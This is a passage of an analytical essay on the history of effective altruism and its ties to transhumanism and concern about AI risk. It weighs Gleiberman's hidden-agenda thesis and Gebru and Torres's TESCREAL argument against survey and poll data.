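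Bostrom became director of the new Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Hanson and Yudkowsky began writing on the blog Overcoming Bias the next year, and LessWrong grew out of it in 2009. Both sites were mostly about reasoning. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky recalled that giving was a rare topic on LessWrong until mid-2010, when an article there argued for donating generously and effectively. Later that year the site held a contest for the best article on efficient charity.

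### From Singer's ethics to the Centre for Effective Altruism

Singer argued in 1972 that someone who would ruin their shoes to save a child from drowning in a pond should also give money to save children far away. Ord, then a graduate student at Oxford, took up this idea in 2007 and launched Giving What We Can informally on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians. He and MacAskill relaunched it in 2009. Its members promised to give at least 10% of their income to the organisations that could best use it to fight poverty in developing countries.

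*Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023), a second paper by Gleiberman, gives the founding dates of the groups that followed. In 2010 Nick Beckstead and two other philosophy students founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, at Rutgers University. MacAskill and Ben Todd started 80,000 Hours in 2011. In February 2012 Ord, MacAskill, Beckstead and Michelle Hutchinson launched the Centre for Effective Altruism, which brought Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours together.

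Some of these people were interested in existential risk well before 2012. Ord thinks that Bostrom introduced him to the subject on the day they met in 2003. Ord was working at Bostrom's institute when he had the idea for Giving What We Can, and Bostrom helped to create its first logo. They also wrote "The Reversal Test" (2006), which argues that much opposition to enhancing human intelligence comes from a bias toward the status quo. Ord, a founder of the effective altruism movement, had therefore defended human enhancement before he founded Giving What We Can.

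Beckstead spoke to journalists about global poverty in 2010 and 2011. In 2011 he also won an essay competition at the Future of Humanity Institute with an extract from his doctoral work on existential risk. Longtermists now treat the finished dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), as a founding text.

### Karnofsky's doubts

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in New York in 2007. That year Karnofsky met people who told him about Yudkowsky's work, and acquaintances such as Shulman and Michael Vassar pointed him to Bostrom's argument for reducing existential risk. GiveWell's leaders thus knew about AI risk almost from the beginning, but they did not recommend donating to prevent it.

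In 2010, Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he doubted that giving to the Singularity Institute would help. In a 2011 exchange with Karnofsky, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn suggested developing "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly. Tallinn admitted that it was hard to know what such tools were worth so far in advance, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

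Karnofsky (2012) published his full criticism, *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. He wrote that the institute's claims were wrong and badly argued, and that its work might even make a catastrophe more likely. He doubted that its staff were competent to carry out their plans, and he rejected the idea that donors should support the institute merely because there was a small chance it was right.

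Karnofsky's main technical objection was that developers might build AI systems as tools rather than agents. A tool would work out a plan and show it to its users, as a mapping program suggests a route, while an agent would carry out the plan itself. In the comments on the post, Yudkowsky replied that specifying a safe tool mathematically would not be much easier than specifying a safe agent. A system administrator added that tools tend to become agents, because once people find a program's answers reliable, they soon let it act on them.

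Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, reviewed a draft and agreed that many of the complaints were correct, especially those about past competence. Karnofsky took this as a significant point in the institute's favour. The exchange suggests that the movement's important figures were not all pursuing the same plan at the time.

### Why he changed his mind

In 2012 Karnofsky assumed that any important topic had experts, and that AI researchers ignored Yudkowsky because they had good counterarguments. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the danger or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss it.

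Karnofsky thought that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made much the same case as the Singularity Institute had, only more carefully, and he would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead, Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that giving AI the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and none of the researchers he read used his own argument about tools. Reports from a conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 persuaded him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

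Technical progress also affected Karnofsky's view. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools. Deep learning made it look very hard to see how a system reached its decisions. By September 2016, he had gone from being sceptical about funding this work to advocating it, as he wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016).

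His change of mind mattered because of the money he helped to direct. In 2011 GiveWell started a project to look for riskier causes, with support from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The project took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017 and is now called Coefficient Giving. In 2016 Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority and that the organisation was placing a larger "bet" on it than on its other causes.

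None of the reasons Karnofsky gave concerns human enhancement or the value of posthumans. But he wrote his account afterwards, and people do not always know why they changed their minds. He shared a house with Beckstead, who had left the Future of Humanity Institute for Open Philanthropy. He acknowledged that his social circle had some influence, though a relatively minor one, and that he had become more willing to trust arguments from effective altruists. Readers can still check part of his account, because the 2012 criticism and Russell's response to Bostrom are both public. He changed his mind just as AI researchers began to take the danger seriously, which would be a coincidence if his friends had been the main cause.

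### Gleiberman's thesis

Gleiberman calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". In her account, its leaders have from the beginning talked to the public about bednets while pursuing a transhumanist agenda, centred on AI, among themselves. Vague phrases such as "doing good", she argues, let them use the same words with both audiences. She followed the movement's public websites for four years, collected more than 12,000 texts, and based her study on 4,836 of them. She didn't interview members because she expected them to be less candid in interviews than online.

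Her most striking evidence is a 2011 conversation on Felicifia. A high-school student remarked that the organisation that became 80,000 Hours always talked about "lives saved". A leader of Giving What We Can, writing under a pseudonym, replied that this was the right way to present the organisation publicly. The leader added that committed members could hear about existential risk, and that the organisation could direct resources to reducing it if an excellent opportunity arose.

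Others said similar things openly. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he valued the rest of effective altruism only because it drew people toward existential risk, and in 2015 that AI should not be the movement's public face. Alexander, who supported AI charities, thought in 2015 that their supporters should be "kind of quiet about it" in public. In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism described recruitment as a funnel, in which a large audience learns the basic ideas and a few become deeply committed.

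Brennan, a prominent effective altruist, had complained about the same practice years before Gleiberman did. In a 2017 post that Gleiberman quotes, Brennan objected that many introductory articles used examples about poverty even though their authors donated only to MIRI. Gleiberman is therefore right that some effective altruists presented the movement misleadingly.

### Testing the thesis

If Gleiberman were right, most of the founders would have held transhumanist goals before they founded anything, and documents from those years would show them planning to use poverty relief to recruit for those goals. They would have avoided discussing AI with newcomers, then moved the money to AI once they had enough recruits. If AI concern had spread by persuasion, some leaders would have opposed it at first, and people would have argued about it openly and changed their minds in response to new evidence.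 Those who remained unconvinced would have kept working on poverty.

The Felicifia conversation comes closest to describing a plan, but the plan concerns existential risk, and the conversation mentions neither enhancement nor posthumans. The writer estimated that only 10–15% of Giving What We Can's general membership was interested in existential risk, although the most committed members were "heavily interested". Like most of the conversations in Gleiberman's study, the exchange took place on a forum that anyone could read, which makes it less likely that leaders were trying to keep their intentions secret.

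Among the founders, Ord and Beckstead fit the thesis fairly well. So does Pablo Stafforini, who founded the Argentine chapter of the World Transhumanist Association in 2003 and later became MacAskill's assistant. Karnofsky does not fit it. Gleiberman cites a January 2013 board meeting at which Karnofsky said he had never believed that evidence was the only way to do the most good. This remark shows that GiveWell's reputation for insisting on proof did not fully reflect his views, but it does not show that he secretly favoured AI work, since he had published his attack on the Singularity Institute eight months earlier.

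Newcomers could learn about the movement's interest in AI, though they might have to look for it. In 2013 Singer apparently thought his younger colleagues' interest in AI was a thought experiment, which suggests they had not made their priorities very clear even to him. But his popular book *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015) has a chapter on Bostrom's argument and MIRI's work. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, was happy to find that the movement's core cared most about the far future, but felt uneasy that its public material gave a different impression. He compared this, with some exaggeration, to "a conspiracy or a church".

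Gleiberman quotes effective altruists who regard donations to poverty charities mainly as a way to protect the movement's reputation. But global health and development received more than 60% of the grant dollars from 2012 to 2023, and a share that large is hard to explain if the main purpose was reputational.

The larger weakness is in Gleiberman's definition of transhumanism, which includes advocating AI, settling space and even promoting prediction markets. Under that definition, anyone who works to make advanced AI safe can seem to serve the transhumanist agenda, whatever they think about changing human beings. To show that the agenda was transhumanist in the narrower sense, she would need evidence about human enhancement, and she does have some. Open Philanthropy gave about $8.3 million to Irina Conboy's anti-ageing research and almost $3 million to Ed Boyden's group at MIT, which works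 on mapping the brain. Gleiberman describes brain mapping as the first step toward digital minds, but it could also help doctors understand brain disease, and a funder with no interest in posthumans could have made both grants.

She also argues that work on AI safety helps to create the technology it is meant to guard against. Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and OpenAI's later release of ChatGPT set off a race to build larger models. Effective altruists may well have hastened the technology they feared. That is a serious criticism of their judgement, but it is poor evidence that they had a hidden intention.

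A movement's leaders can also plan to recruit people to a cause and still persuade them of it. A church may run a soup kitchen partly to win converts. People may object that it should have told them so, but the converts may still be sincere, and the kitchen still feeds people. Gleiberman herself has "no doubt" that effective altruists sincerely believe they are doing good. She quotes MacAskill's 2012 remark that newcomers often begin with poverty or animals and are then "convinced by the arguments" about existential risk. She treats the remark as a sign of the early agenda, but it describes persuasion just as well, and MacAskill made it publicly in the year the movement formally began.

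### How members arrived

In May 2014, *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* (Hurford, Reese and colleagues) asked 813 people who identified with the movement where they had first heard of it.

| First heard of effective altruism through | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 255 | 31% |
| A friend | 119 | 15% |
| Giving What We Can | 82 | 10% |
| 80,000 Hours | 41 | 5% |
| GiveWell | 39 | 5% |
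| Singer's TED talk | 37 | 5% |
| Facebook | 35 | 4% |
| The Life You Can Save, a charity evaluator linked to Singer | 32 | 4% |
| Another source, or no answer | 173 | 21% |

LessWrong was the largest single source, which supports the critics' view that the rationalist community supplied many early members. But Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, GiveWell and the two sources connected with Singer together brought in 231 people (28%), nearly as many as LessWrong.

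LessWrong's true share was probably smaller. The organisers advertised the survey there but not on the websites of GiveWell, Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours or The Life You Can Save, and Hurford and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the figure. If people who had heard of the movement through LessWrong were twice as likely as others to take part, their share would have been about 19%. These people also did not necessarily learn about AI there. The site was publishing articles about efficient charity by 2010, so a reader could have become interested in funding bednets instead.

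The same survey shows that concern about AI was widely known among members. When respondents could name as many causes as they liked, 332 (41%) supported work on AI risk and 579 (71%) supported work on poverty. Of the respondents, 211 had donated to the Against Malaria Foundation and 77 to MIRI. These figures also probably give too much weight to LessWrong, but even half as much support for AI work would have been difficult to hide from anyone who met other members.

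### How members changed their priorities

Rethink Charity asked people in the 2019 EA Survey whether they now prioritised a different cause from the one they had favoured when they joined. Of the 1,944 who answered, 42% said they did. Among those who had changed, 57% had moved away from global poverty and about 54% had moved toward reducing long-term and catastrophic risks.

Both percentages are shares of everyone who changed cause, including people who had started with climate change or animal welfare, so 54% is not the share of people leaving global poverty who moved to the long-term future. Because the 57% who left global poverty and the 54% who moved to the long-term future add up to 111%, at least 11% of the changers must have done both, and at most 54% could have. That is between about 5% and 23% of everyone who answered the question.

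Even these limits are approximate. The survey did not directly ask people which cause they had moved to, so Rethink Charity inferred it from a question that made respondents choose one of five broad causes. The cause they chose may not have been their real priority. The long-term category also covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. When the analysts used the more detailed ratings, they found that people who had started with poverty had spread over many causes. More of them had moved to AI than to any other cause, but they were far from a majority.

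Among respondents who chose the long-term future, 55% had changed causes since joining. Many therefore came to care about it after joining, though some may only have switched from one long-term danger to another. The other 45% reported no change and probably brought this priority with them. By contrast, 84% of those who chose global poverty had never changed causes.

Persuasion would produce roughly this pattern, but so would a successful funnel, so researchers can't tell from the figures which one occurred. The figures also leave out anyone who felt tricked and left. Researchers could learn more by asking people what changed their minds and whether they knew about the movement's interest in AI when they joined. If most of the converts did know, Gleiberman's account of a hidden agenda would explain very few of their conversions.

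### What ancestry can prove

Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed the best-known arguments about AI risk, people from Bostrom's institute helped found and run effective altruism's organisations, and Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn paid for much of the work. This helps explain why effective altruists took up AI rather than some other neglected danger, and why they describe it in Bostrom's terms.

The concern's transhumanist origins do not show what people who took it up later believe. Karnofsky learned about AI risk from people who admired Bostrom, but he accepted it for reasons that had nothing to do with becoming posthuman. Someone who joined the movement through a malaria charity in 2018 may never have heard of the Extropians. A line of descent reveals less about the people at the end of it as it gets longer, which is also a problem for critics who trace the movement back to eugenics.

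If a thousand effective altruists fear AI because they have all read the same two authors, their agreement is closer to two independent judgements than to a thousand. This is a good reason not to treat the popularity of AI concern within the movement as proof that the danger is real, whether or not the two authors were transhumanists.

A survey that followed the same people over time, as suggested earlier, could also show whether transhumanism spread along with concern about AI. If members who took up AI risk after joining became keener on radical enhancement, and those who kept focusing on poverty did not, that would suggest the two beliefs spread together. If their views on enhancement barely changed, that would suggest effective altruists adopted transhumanists' worry about AI without their enthusiasm for enhancement.

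## Who else worries about AI, and which transhumanists do not

If transhumanism were the main reason effective altruists worry about AI, people with no transhumanist ties should worry much less than effective altruists do, and transhumanists outside the movement should worry a lot. Surveys that cover only effective altruists can't test either prediction. Even if every transhumanist in the movement feared AI, that would be weak evidence that transhumanism was the cause if people who had never heard of it feared AI just as much.

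### The American public

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% of American adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 11% were not concerned at all. Very few of the worried 73% can be effective altruists, because the movement has only tens of thousands of members. Some of the worried respondents would no doubt like to live to 150, but probably few answered as they did because they hope to become posthuman, since most of the public is unaware of transhumanism.

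Their worry differs somewhat from the one Brennan describes. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The 73% may therefore overstate how many Americans fear losing control of AI, but the 33% is too low, because someone who worries more about misuse may also worry about autonomous agents.

Quinnipiac also found that 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. 30% thought companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, likewise describes the public as wanting to slow AI development but not stop it.

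The spread of transhumanism doesn't seem to explain changes in concern over time either. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity, and 61% were in September 2026. Among conservatives, the figure barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Belief in radical enhancement could hardly have spread fast enough among liberals to explain a 19-point rise in three years. News about AI and changes in party politics are more likely explanations.

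Torres believes that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. If that is right and transhumanism makes people fear AI, technology workers should be unusually afraid of it. But a YouGov survey found that 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans. This is only a rough test, because the question was not specifically about AI and most technology workers have never worked in Silicon Valley.

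Clearer Thinking tried to predict people's concern about AI from their characteristics and could explain only 8% of the variation. Political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. Only spirituality and being a woman had noticeable predictive power, and both effects were very modest. Transhumanists in existing surveys are mostly secular men, so the people who worry about AI do not resemble them. Of the study's 16 concerns, respondents worried least that AI systems might suffer, so most of the public evidently fears AI without caring much about the welfare of digital minds.

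### AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and only about 9% were AI safety researchers. Even if every safety researcher agreed, so did about 76% of the other respondents.

The 78% is weaker evidence than it looks. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, so at least 21% agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently think that engineers should take a danger seriously and that newspapers exaggerate it, but that person might not give the danger high priority. Also, only about 10% of the 1,090 people invited took part. If half of those who did not reply would have agreed, the share among everyone invited would be about 53%.

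*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* also offers a small test of whether people concerned about AI tend to sympathize with digital minds. In the survey, 57% of respondents agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may be moral patients. The correlation between this view and the view that researchers should be concerned was only 0.11, too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. Respondents who took AI welfare seriously were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.24), but this accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The belief that an AI could suffer is the closest thing to a transhumanist belief in the questionnaire, though it is not itself transhumanism.

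### Opponents of transhumanism who want limits on AI

Some people want to restrict AI because they reject transhumanism. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, made this argument at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, saying that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *ICYMI*, 2025). In his view, the leaders of Silicon Valley are repeating the mistake of Gilgamesh, the king in an ancient epic who looks for a plant that restores youth, loses it to a serpent, and goes home mortal but still human. He said the technology they are building serves transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe".

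Hawley proposed that only humans should drive cars and trucks, that people should be able to sue companies that take their data, and that the government should inspect all frontier AI systems. In the speech he dwelt on lost jobs, concentrated power and harm to children, and didn't mention extinction. The speech alone would not show AI concern as defined here, but later that month Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the government test advanced systems for dangers including loss of human control.

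WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* reports that Hawley was "far from the only speaker to denounce transhumanism" at the conference. Other conservatives thought the attack was misdirected. A reply in the magazine The American Conservative called transhumanism a "fringe notion" and said it was silly to treat it as conservatism's main enemy. If the reply is right, Hawley overestimates the number of transhumanists, but his example still shows that a person can oppose both transhumanism and unrestricted AI.

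Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, is an even clearer example. He wrote the foreword to *Dark Aeon*, a 2023 book against transhumanism by Joe Allen, who covers the subject for Bannon's programme. In October 2025 Bannon signed the Future of Life Institute's "Statement on Superintelligence", which names human extinction among the dangers and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The institute has long had ties to effective altruism, but signing the statement doesn't make someone an effective altruist or a transhumanist.

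Pope Leo XIV (2026) takes a similar position on transhumanism in *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter to the Church on AI and the human person. He describes humanity as choosing between building "a new Tower of Babel" and a better city. He discusses transhumanism and posthumanism as narratives underlying the promises of AI, and contrasts them with grace, which he considers the authentic way to become "more than human". The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* quotes his call to "disarm" AI, by which he means preventing technology from dominating humanity and freeing it from monopolies, without rejecting it.

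Leo XIV clearly opposes transhumanism and wants limits on AI. It is less clear whether he shares the concern about advanced AI, because his letter's main topics include truth, work, freedom and war, and someone could agree with everything he says about them while thinking a machine takeover is impossible.

These critics complicate the link between transhumanism and fear of AI, because the same vision of a posthuman future can lead one person to build AI carefully and another to try to stop it. If a survey found concern about AI among people who had thought a lot about transhumanism, researchers would also need to ask whether those people supported or opposed transhumanism.

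### Transhumanists who are not worried

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has led Humanity+ (formerly the World Transhumanist Association), has long rejected the case for alarm. In 2010 he published a blog post called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". The idea was that building advanced AI without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race, and Goertzel thought the institute had never given a solid argument for it. He agreed that the ethics of AI was important, but wanted researchers to learn about it by building early systems and studying how they behaved.

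Andreessen is more dismissive. In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", he wrote that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals, it doesn't want to kill you". His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published later that year, claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He is less clearly a transhumanist than Goertzel. The manifesto has a section headed "Becoming Technological Supermen" and honours the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a leading transhumanist, but someone could share its enthusiasm for technology without wanting to change human nature.

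Kurzweil, a transhumanist, declined to support the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause. He called its criterion, systems more powerful than GPT-4, "too vague to be practical", and pointed to AI's benefits for medicine. He has also written about AI's dangers for many years, so his opposition to a pause doesn't mean he saw no risk.

These men disagree with Yudkowsky about how dangerous AI is, although all of them expect technology to transform human life. Their transhumanism may even make them less cautious, because, as Bostrom's calculation about lifespans showed, the hope of a much longer life is a reason to accept more risk. Transhumanism can make superhuman AI seem more likely, and so more worth worrying about, but also more desirable.

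### Polls of transhumanists

We can't tell how common a view is from a few prominent people, and the polls of transhumanists are old. In 2013 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes had founded, polled its readers. *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (Hughes, 2013) reports that almost half supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent, a quarter supported transhumanism but not singularitarianism, and a third supported neither. About a third of the transhumanists were therefore indifferent or hostile to singularitarianism, although the TESCREAL acronym includes both views.

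This does not show that a third of transhumanists were unworried about AI. A singularitarian may expect a wonderful future, and someone who rejects the idea of a sudden transformation may still fear that AI will do great harm gradually. Hughes thought that people overestimated the chance of a "hard take-off", in which AI becomes superhuman very quickly, but he wanted governments to prepare to control dangerous AI. Readers of every political persuasion wanted the institute to give global catastrophic risks higher priority.

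The poll is more useful for its measure of transhumanism. Support for the label was strongly related to answers about cognitive enhancement, radically longer lives, choosing children's genes and mind uploading. Most of these questions came from a set that the World Transhumanist Association wrote in 2006. Researchers could reuse the poll's questions to measure transhumanism among effective altruists.

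The organisers of the July 2012 Terasem survey found its 818 respondents mainly through social media. Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, reports that 90% of them were male and 81% were not religious. Pellissier reports no question about the danger of AI, but one question was about respondents' predictions for the next 50 to 100 years.

| Prediction | Share |
|---|---|
| Accelerating progress, then a Singularity | 56.5% |
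| Slow progress | 25.8% |
| Expansion through the solar system within 100 years | 13.3% |
| Expansion through the galaxy within 50 years | 1.0% |
| Human extinction within 100 years | 2.8% |
| Human extinction within 50 years | 0.9% |

Fewer than 4% predicted extinction from any cause, but the rest didn't necessarily think it unlikely. A respondent who gave extinction a 30% chance and a Singularity a 60% chance would have chosen the Singularity, and might still have considered AI safety the world's most important problem. When respondents named their top ambitions, the most popular were brain enhancement (85.1%), good health (84.8%) and radical life extension (80.4%). None of the results Pellissier lists concern making AI safe.

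Both polls predate Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the AI systems of the past decade, so transhumanists may be much more worried now. The polls are good evidence that early transhumanists had many different expectations of the future, but they don't measure what share of transhumanists fear AI today.

### Worry and priority

Many people who tell pollsters that AI is frightening give the subject little further thought. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June. In it, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% both expected extinction and ranked AI that highly.

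Some of these voters may have thought that politicians could do nothing about the danger, or had two more urgent problems, such as rent and medical bills. Jain argues that the danger will remain theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. The public's 73% is close to the 70% of effective altruists who rate AI risks a top or near-top priority, but this does not mean that the two groups care equally. Effective altruists stand out mainly for thinking that the worry should determine where money and effort go.

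The EA Survey totals make it unlikely that transhumanism explains this difference, at least for one transhumanist belief. Among respondents who did not agree about digital minds, at least 59% must have given AI a top or near-top rating. That is far above the 6% of voters who chose AI as a leading issue, although the questions differ. If only top ratings count, this minimum falls to 11%, and the share would be about 26% under the illustrative correlation of 0.3 used earlier.

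Much of the difference must therefore come from something other than valuing digital minds. Effective altruists compare causes deliberately and have often read the arguments about AI at length, and many will act on small probabilities of enormous harm. Hopes for radical enhancement could also contribute, since agreement about digital minds doesn't measure those hopes.

Even for effective altruists, rating a cause highly takes less commitment than donating to it or devoting a career to it. In the 2014 survey, at most 23% of the people who supported work on AI risk had donated to MIRI, then the best-known organisation in the field. Some will have donated elsewhere or worked on the problem themselves. Still, a fair comparison with the public would cover what both groups had done as well as what they believed.

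### The eight combinations

Effective altruism, AI concern and transhumanism can each be present or absent in a person, which makes eight combinations. Gebru, for example, has none of the three. In 2023 she and three colleagues objected that the call for a pause focused on hypothetical risks and neglected the harm AI was already doing. She wants strict regulation of AI, but for reasons other than preventing a machine takeover.

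In the table, the survey figures count a top or near-top rating as AI concern and agreement about digital minds as transhumanism.

| Effective altruist | AI concern | Transhumanist | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Toby Ord |
| Yes | Yes | No | At least 43% of EA Survey respondents |
| Yes | No | Yes | Probably a few EA Survey respondents |
| Yes | No | No | At least 3% of EA Survey respondents |
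| No | Yes | Yes | Nick Bostrom in 2002, before effective altruism had a name |
| No | Yes | No | Steve Bannon and, judging by his bill, Josh Hawley |
| No | No | Yes | Ben Goertzel |
| No | No | No | Timnit Gebru |

The row for transhumanist effective altruists who do not prioritise AI is the least certain. Given the survey totals, it could be empty. If the two beliefs were unrelated, about 8% of respondents would belong there. If their correlation were 0.3, about 2% would, or some 37 of the 1,850 people who rated causes in 2024. An example would be an effective altruist who cared most about curing ageing and thought superhuman AI was centuries away.

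One example in a row shows that the combination is possible, but not how many people share it. A pollster could find out by asking effective altruists and a random sample of the public the same questions about AI priority and human enhancement. Suppose that, outside the movement, 20% of non-transhumanists and 25% of transhumanists gave AI high priority, while inside it the figures were 60% and 75%. Transhumanism would then be associated with a difference of 5 to 15 percentage points, and membership of the movement with a difference of 40 to 50. The critics' account would fit better if transhumanism were associated with the larger difference.

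## Whether to treat these communities as one movement

Communities can belong in the same history even if many of their members disagree. Many people who vote for Britain's Labour Party are not socialists, but a history of British socialism would be badly incomplete without the party. Gebru and Torres were making a historical argument of this kind when they grouped effective altruism with transhumanism. Their argument could still hold if most effective altruists turned out to have no wish to become posthuman.

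### Gebru and Torres's case

In their April 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres asked which ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). As Jaiswal explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they read leading figures' writings, collected journalists' reports on projects and their funding, and drew on histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

Gebru and Torres trace the ideologies back to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by influencing which traits people inherit. First-wave eugenicists encouraged some people to have children and stopped others from having them. A second wave began in the 1990s, after genetic engineering had made it seem possible to improve people within one generation. Gebru and Torres place modern transhumanism in the second wave, but it has a direct link to the first through Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised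 the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

The ideologies also share founders and funders. Globaia, a website that summarises the paper, lists 18 leading figures, five of them under more than one ideology: Bostrom under four, Yudkowsky under three, and More, MacAskill and Ord under two each. The funders Gebru and Torres name include Tallinn, Moskovitz, Andreessen, Elon Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres estimate that current and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle.

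According to Gebru and Torres, followers of all seven ideologies look forward to a technological utopia in which superintelligent AI ends scarcity and death and posthumans spread through the universe. Followers also fear that the same AI could kill everyone if its makers get it wrong. Gebru and Torres therefore treat hope and fear about AGI as "two sides of the same coin", and compare the whole outlook to a religion with its own paradise and apocalypse.

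They also argue that the prejudices of first-wave eugenicists survive in these communities, especially as an "obsession" with IQ. Torres found a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, and complains in Truthdig that Bostrom apologised for using a slur but did not withdraw the claim about race and intelligence. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a scoring system that took points away from people with an ordinary IQ. These examples involve influential people and organisations, but they can't show how common such attitudes are. Researchers would have to compare these communities with people of similar education, such as economists or software engineers.

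The paper's main claim is causal. Gebru and Torres write that "TESCREAList ideologies drive the AGI race", and add that not everyone trying to build AGI holds these views. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, attributes "much of this goal" to the ideologies, which leaves room for other causes. A survey of effective altruists can't refute this claim directly, because a few founders and funders could start a race that most members of their communities opposed. Other writers sometimes turn it into a claim about members. *Whose Safety?* attributes the "ultimate fantasy" of creating artificial superintelligence to most of the bundle's proponents, which a survey could test.

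The claim about the race depends on why the companies began and why they continue, and the evidence about why they began is fairly good. Religion News Service reports in *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was critical in the decision to start the company. In *TESCREALism* (2023), an interview with Sirius, Torres said that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had once received $100,000 from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

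Ideology is a weaker explanation for why the race to build AGI continues. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google also expect to make billions of dollars from AI. If companies whose founders had no ties to these communities pursued AGI just as hard, profit and competition would probably be enough to explain the race today. The philosopher Seth Lazar objects that the TESCREAL account "ignores many other strands in the history of AI".

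Gebru and Torres's practical advice does not depend on this history. They argue that nobody can design proper safety tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, and urge developers to build systems with well-defined uses instead. An engineer could agree with them about testing and still think they are wrong about eugenics.

### Who counts as a TESCREAList

Torres defines "TESCREAList" in two ways in a 2023 Truthdig article. In the strict sense, a TESCREAList is someone who "endorses most or all of this bundle". In the broad sense, it is anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies", and Torres gives Bostrom, Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Musk, Altman and Bankman-Fried as examples.

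The strict definition requires a person to endorse at least four of the seven ideologies. Torres describes extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations of transhumanism, which leaves only rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism outside it. Someone who endorsed all three would still be one short, so nobody can meet the strict definition without accepting some form of transhumanism. An effective altruist who is also a longtermist meets the broad definition, however, even if they strongly oppose anyone becoming posthuman.

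The table applies both definitions, and Torres's later one, to five invented people. The later definition covers only those who think we ought to create posthumans.

| Person | Strict definition | Broad definition | Later definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria donor in the effective altruism movement with no interest in the other ideologies | No | No | No |
| Effective altruist and longtermist who wants people to stay as they are | No | Yes | No |
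| Rationalist, effective altruist and longtermist with no view on enhancement | No | Yes | No |
| Opponent of transhumanism who takes a grant from an effective altruist funder and works at a rationalist organisation | No | Probably | No |
| Transhumanist, Extropian, singularitarian and cosmist who wants a posthuman species | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The grant recipient is a doubtful case because a person can be "linked" to an ideology through a job or a friend without believing it. The strict definition also has a problem, because Brennan defines singularitarianism as the belief that humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future, whether or not the believer thinks this would be good. The rationalist in the third row would therefore become a strict TESCREAList just by expecting superhuman AI before 2060.

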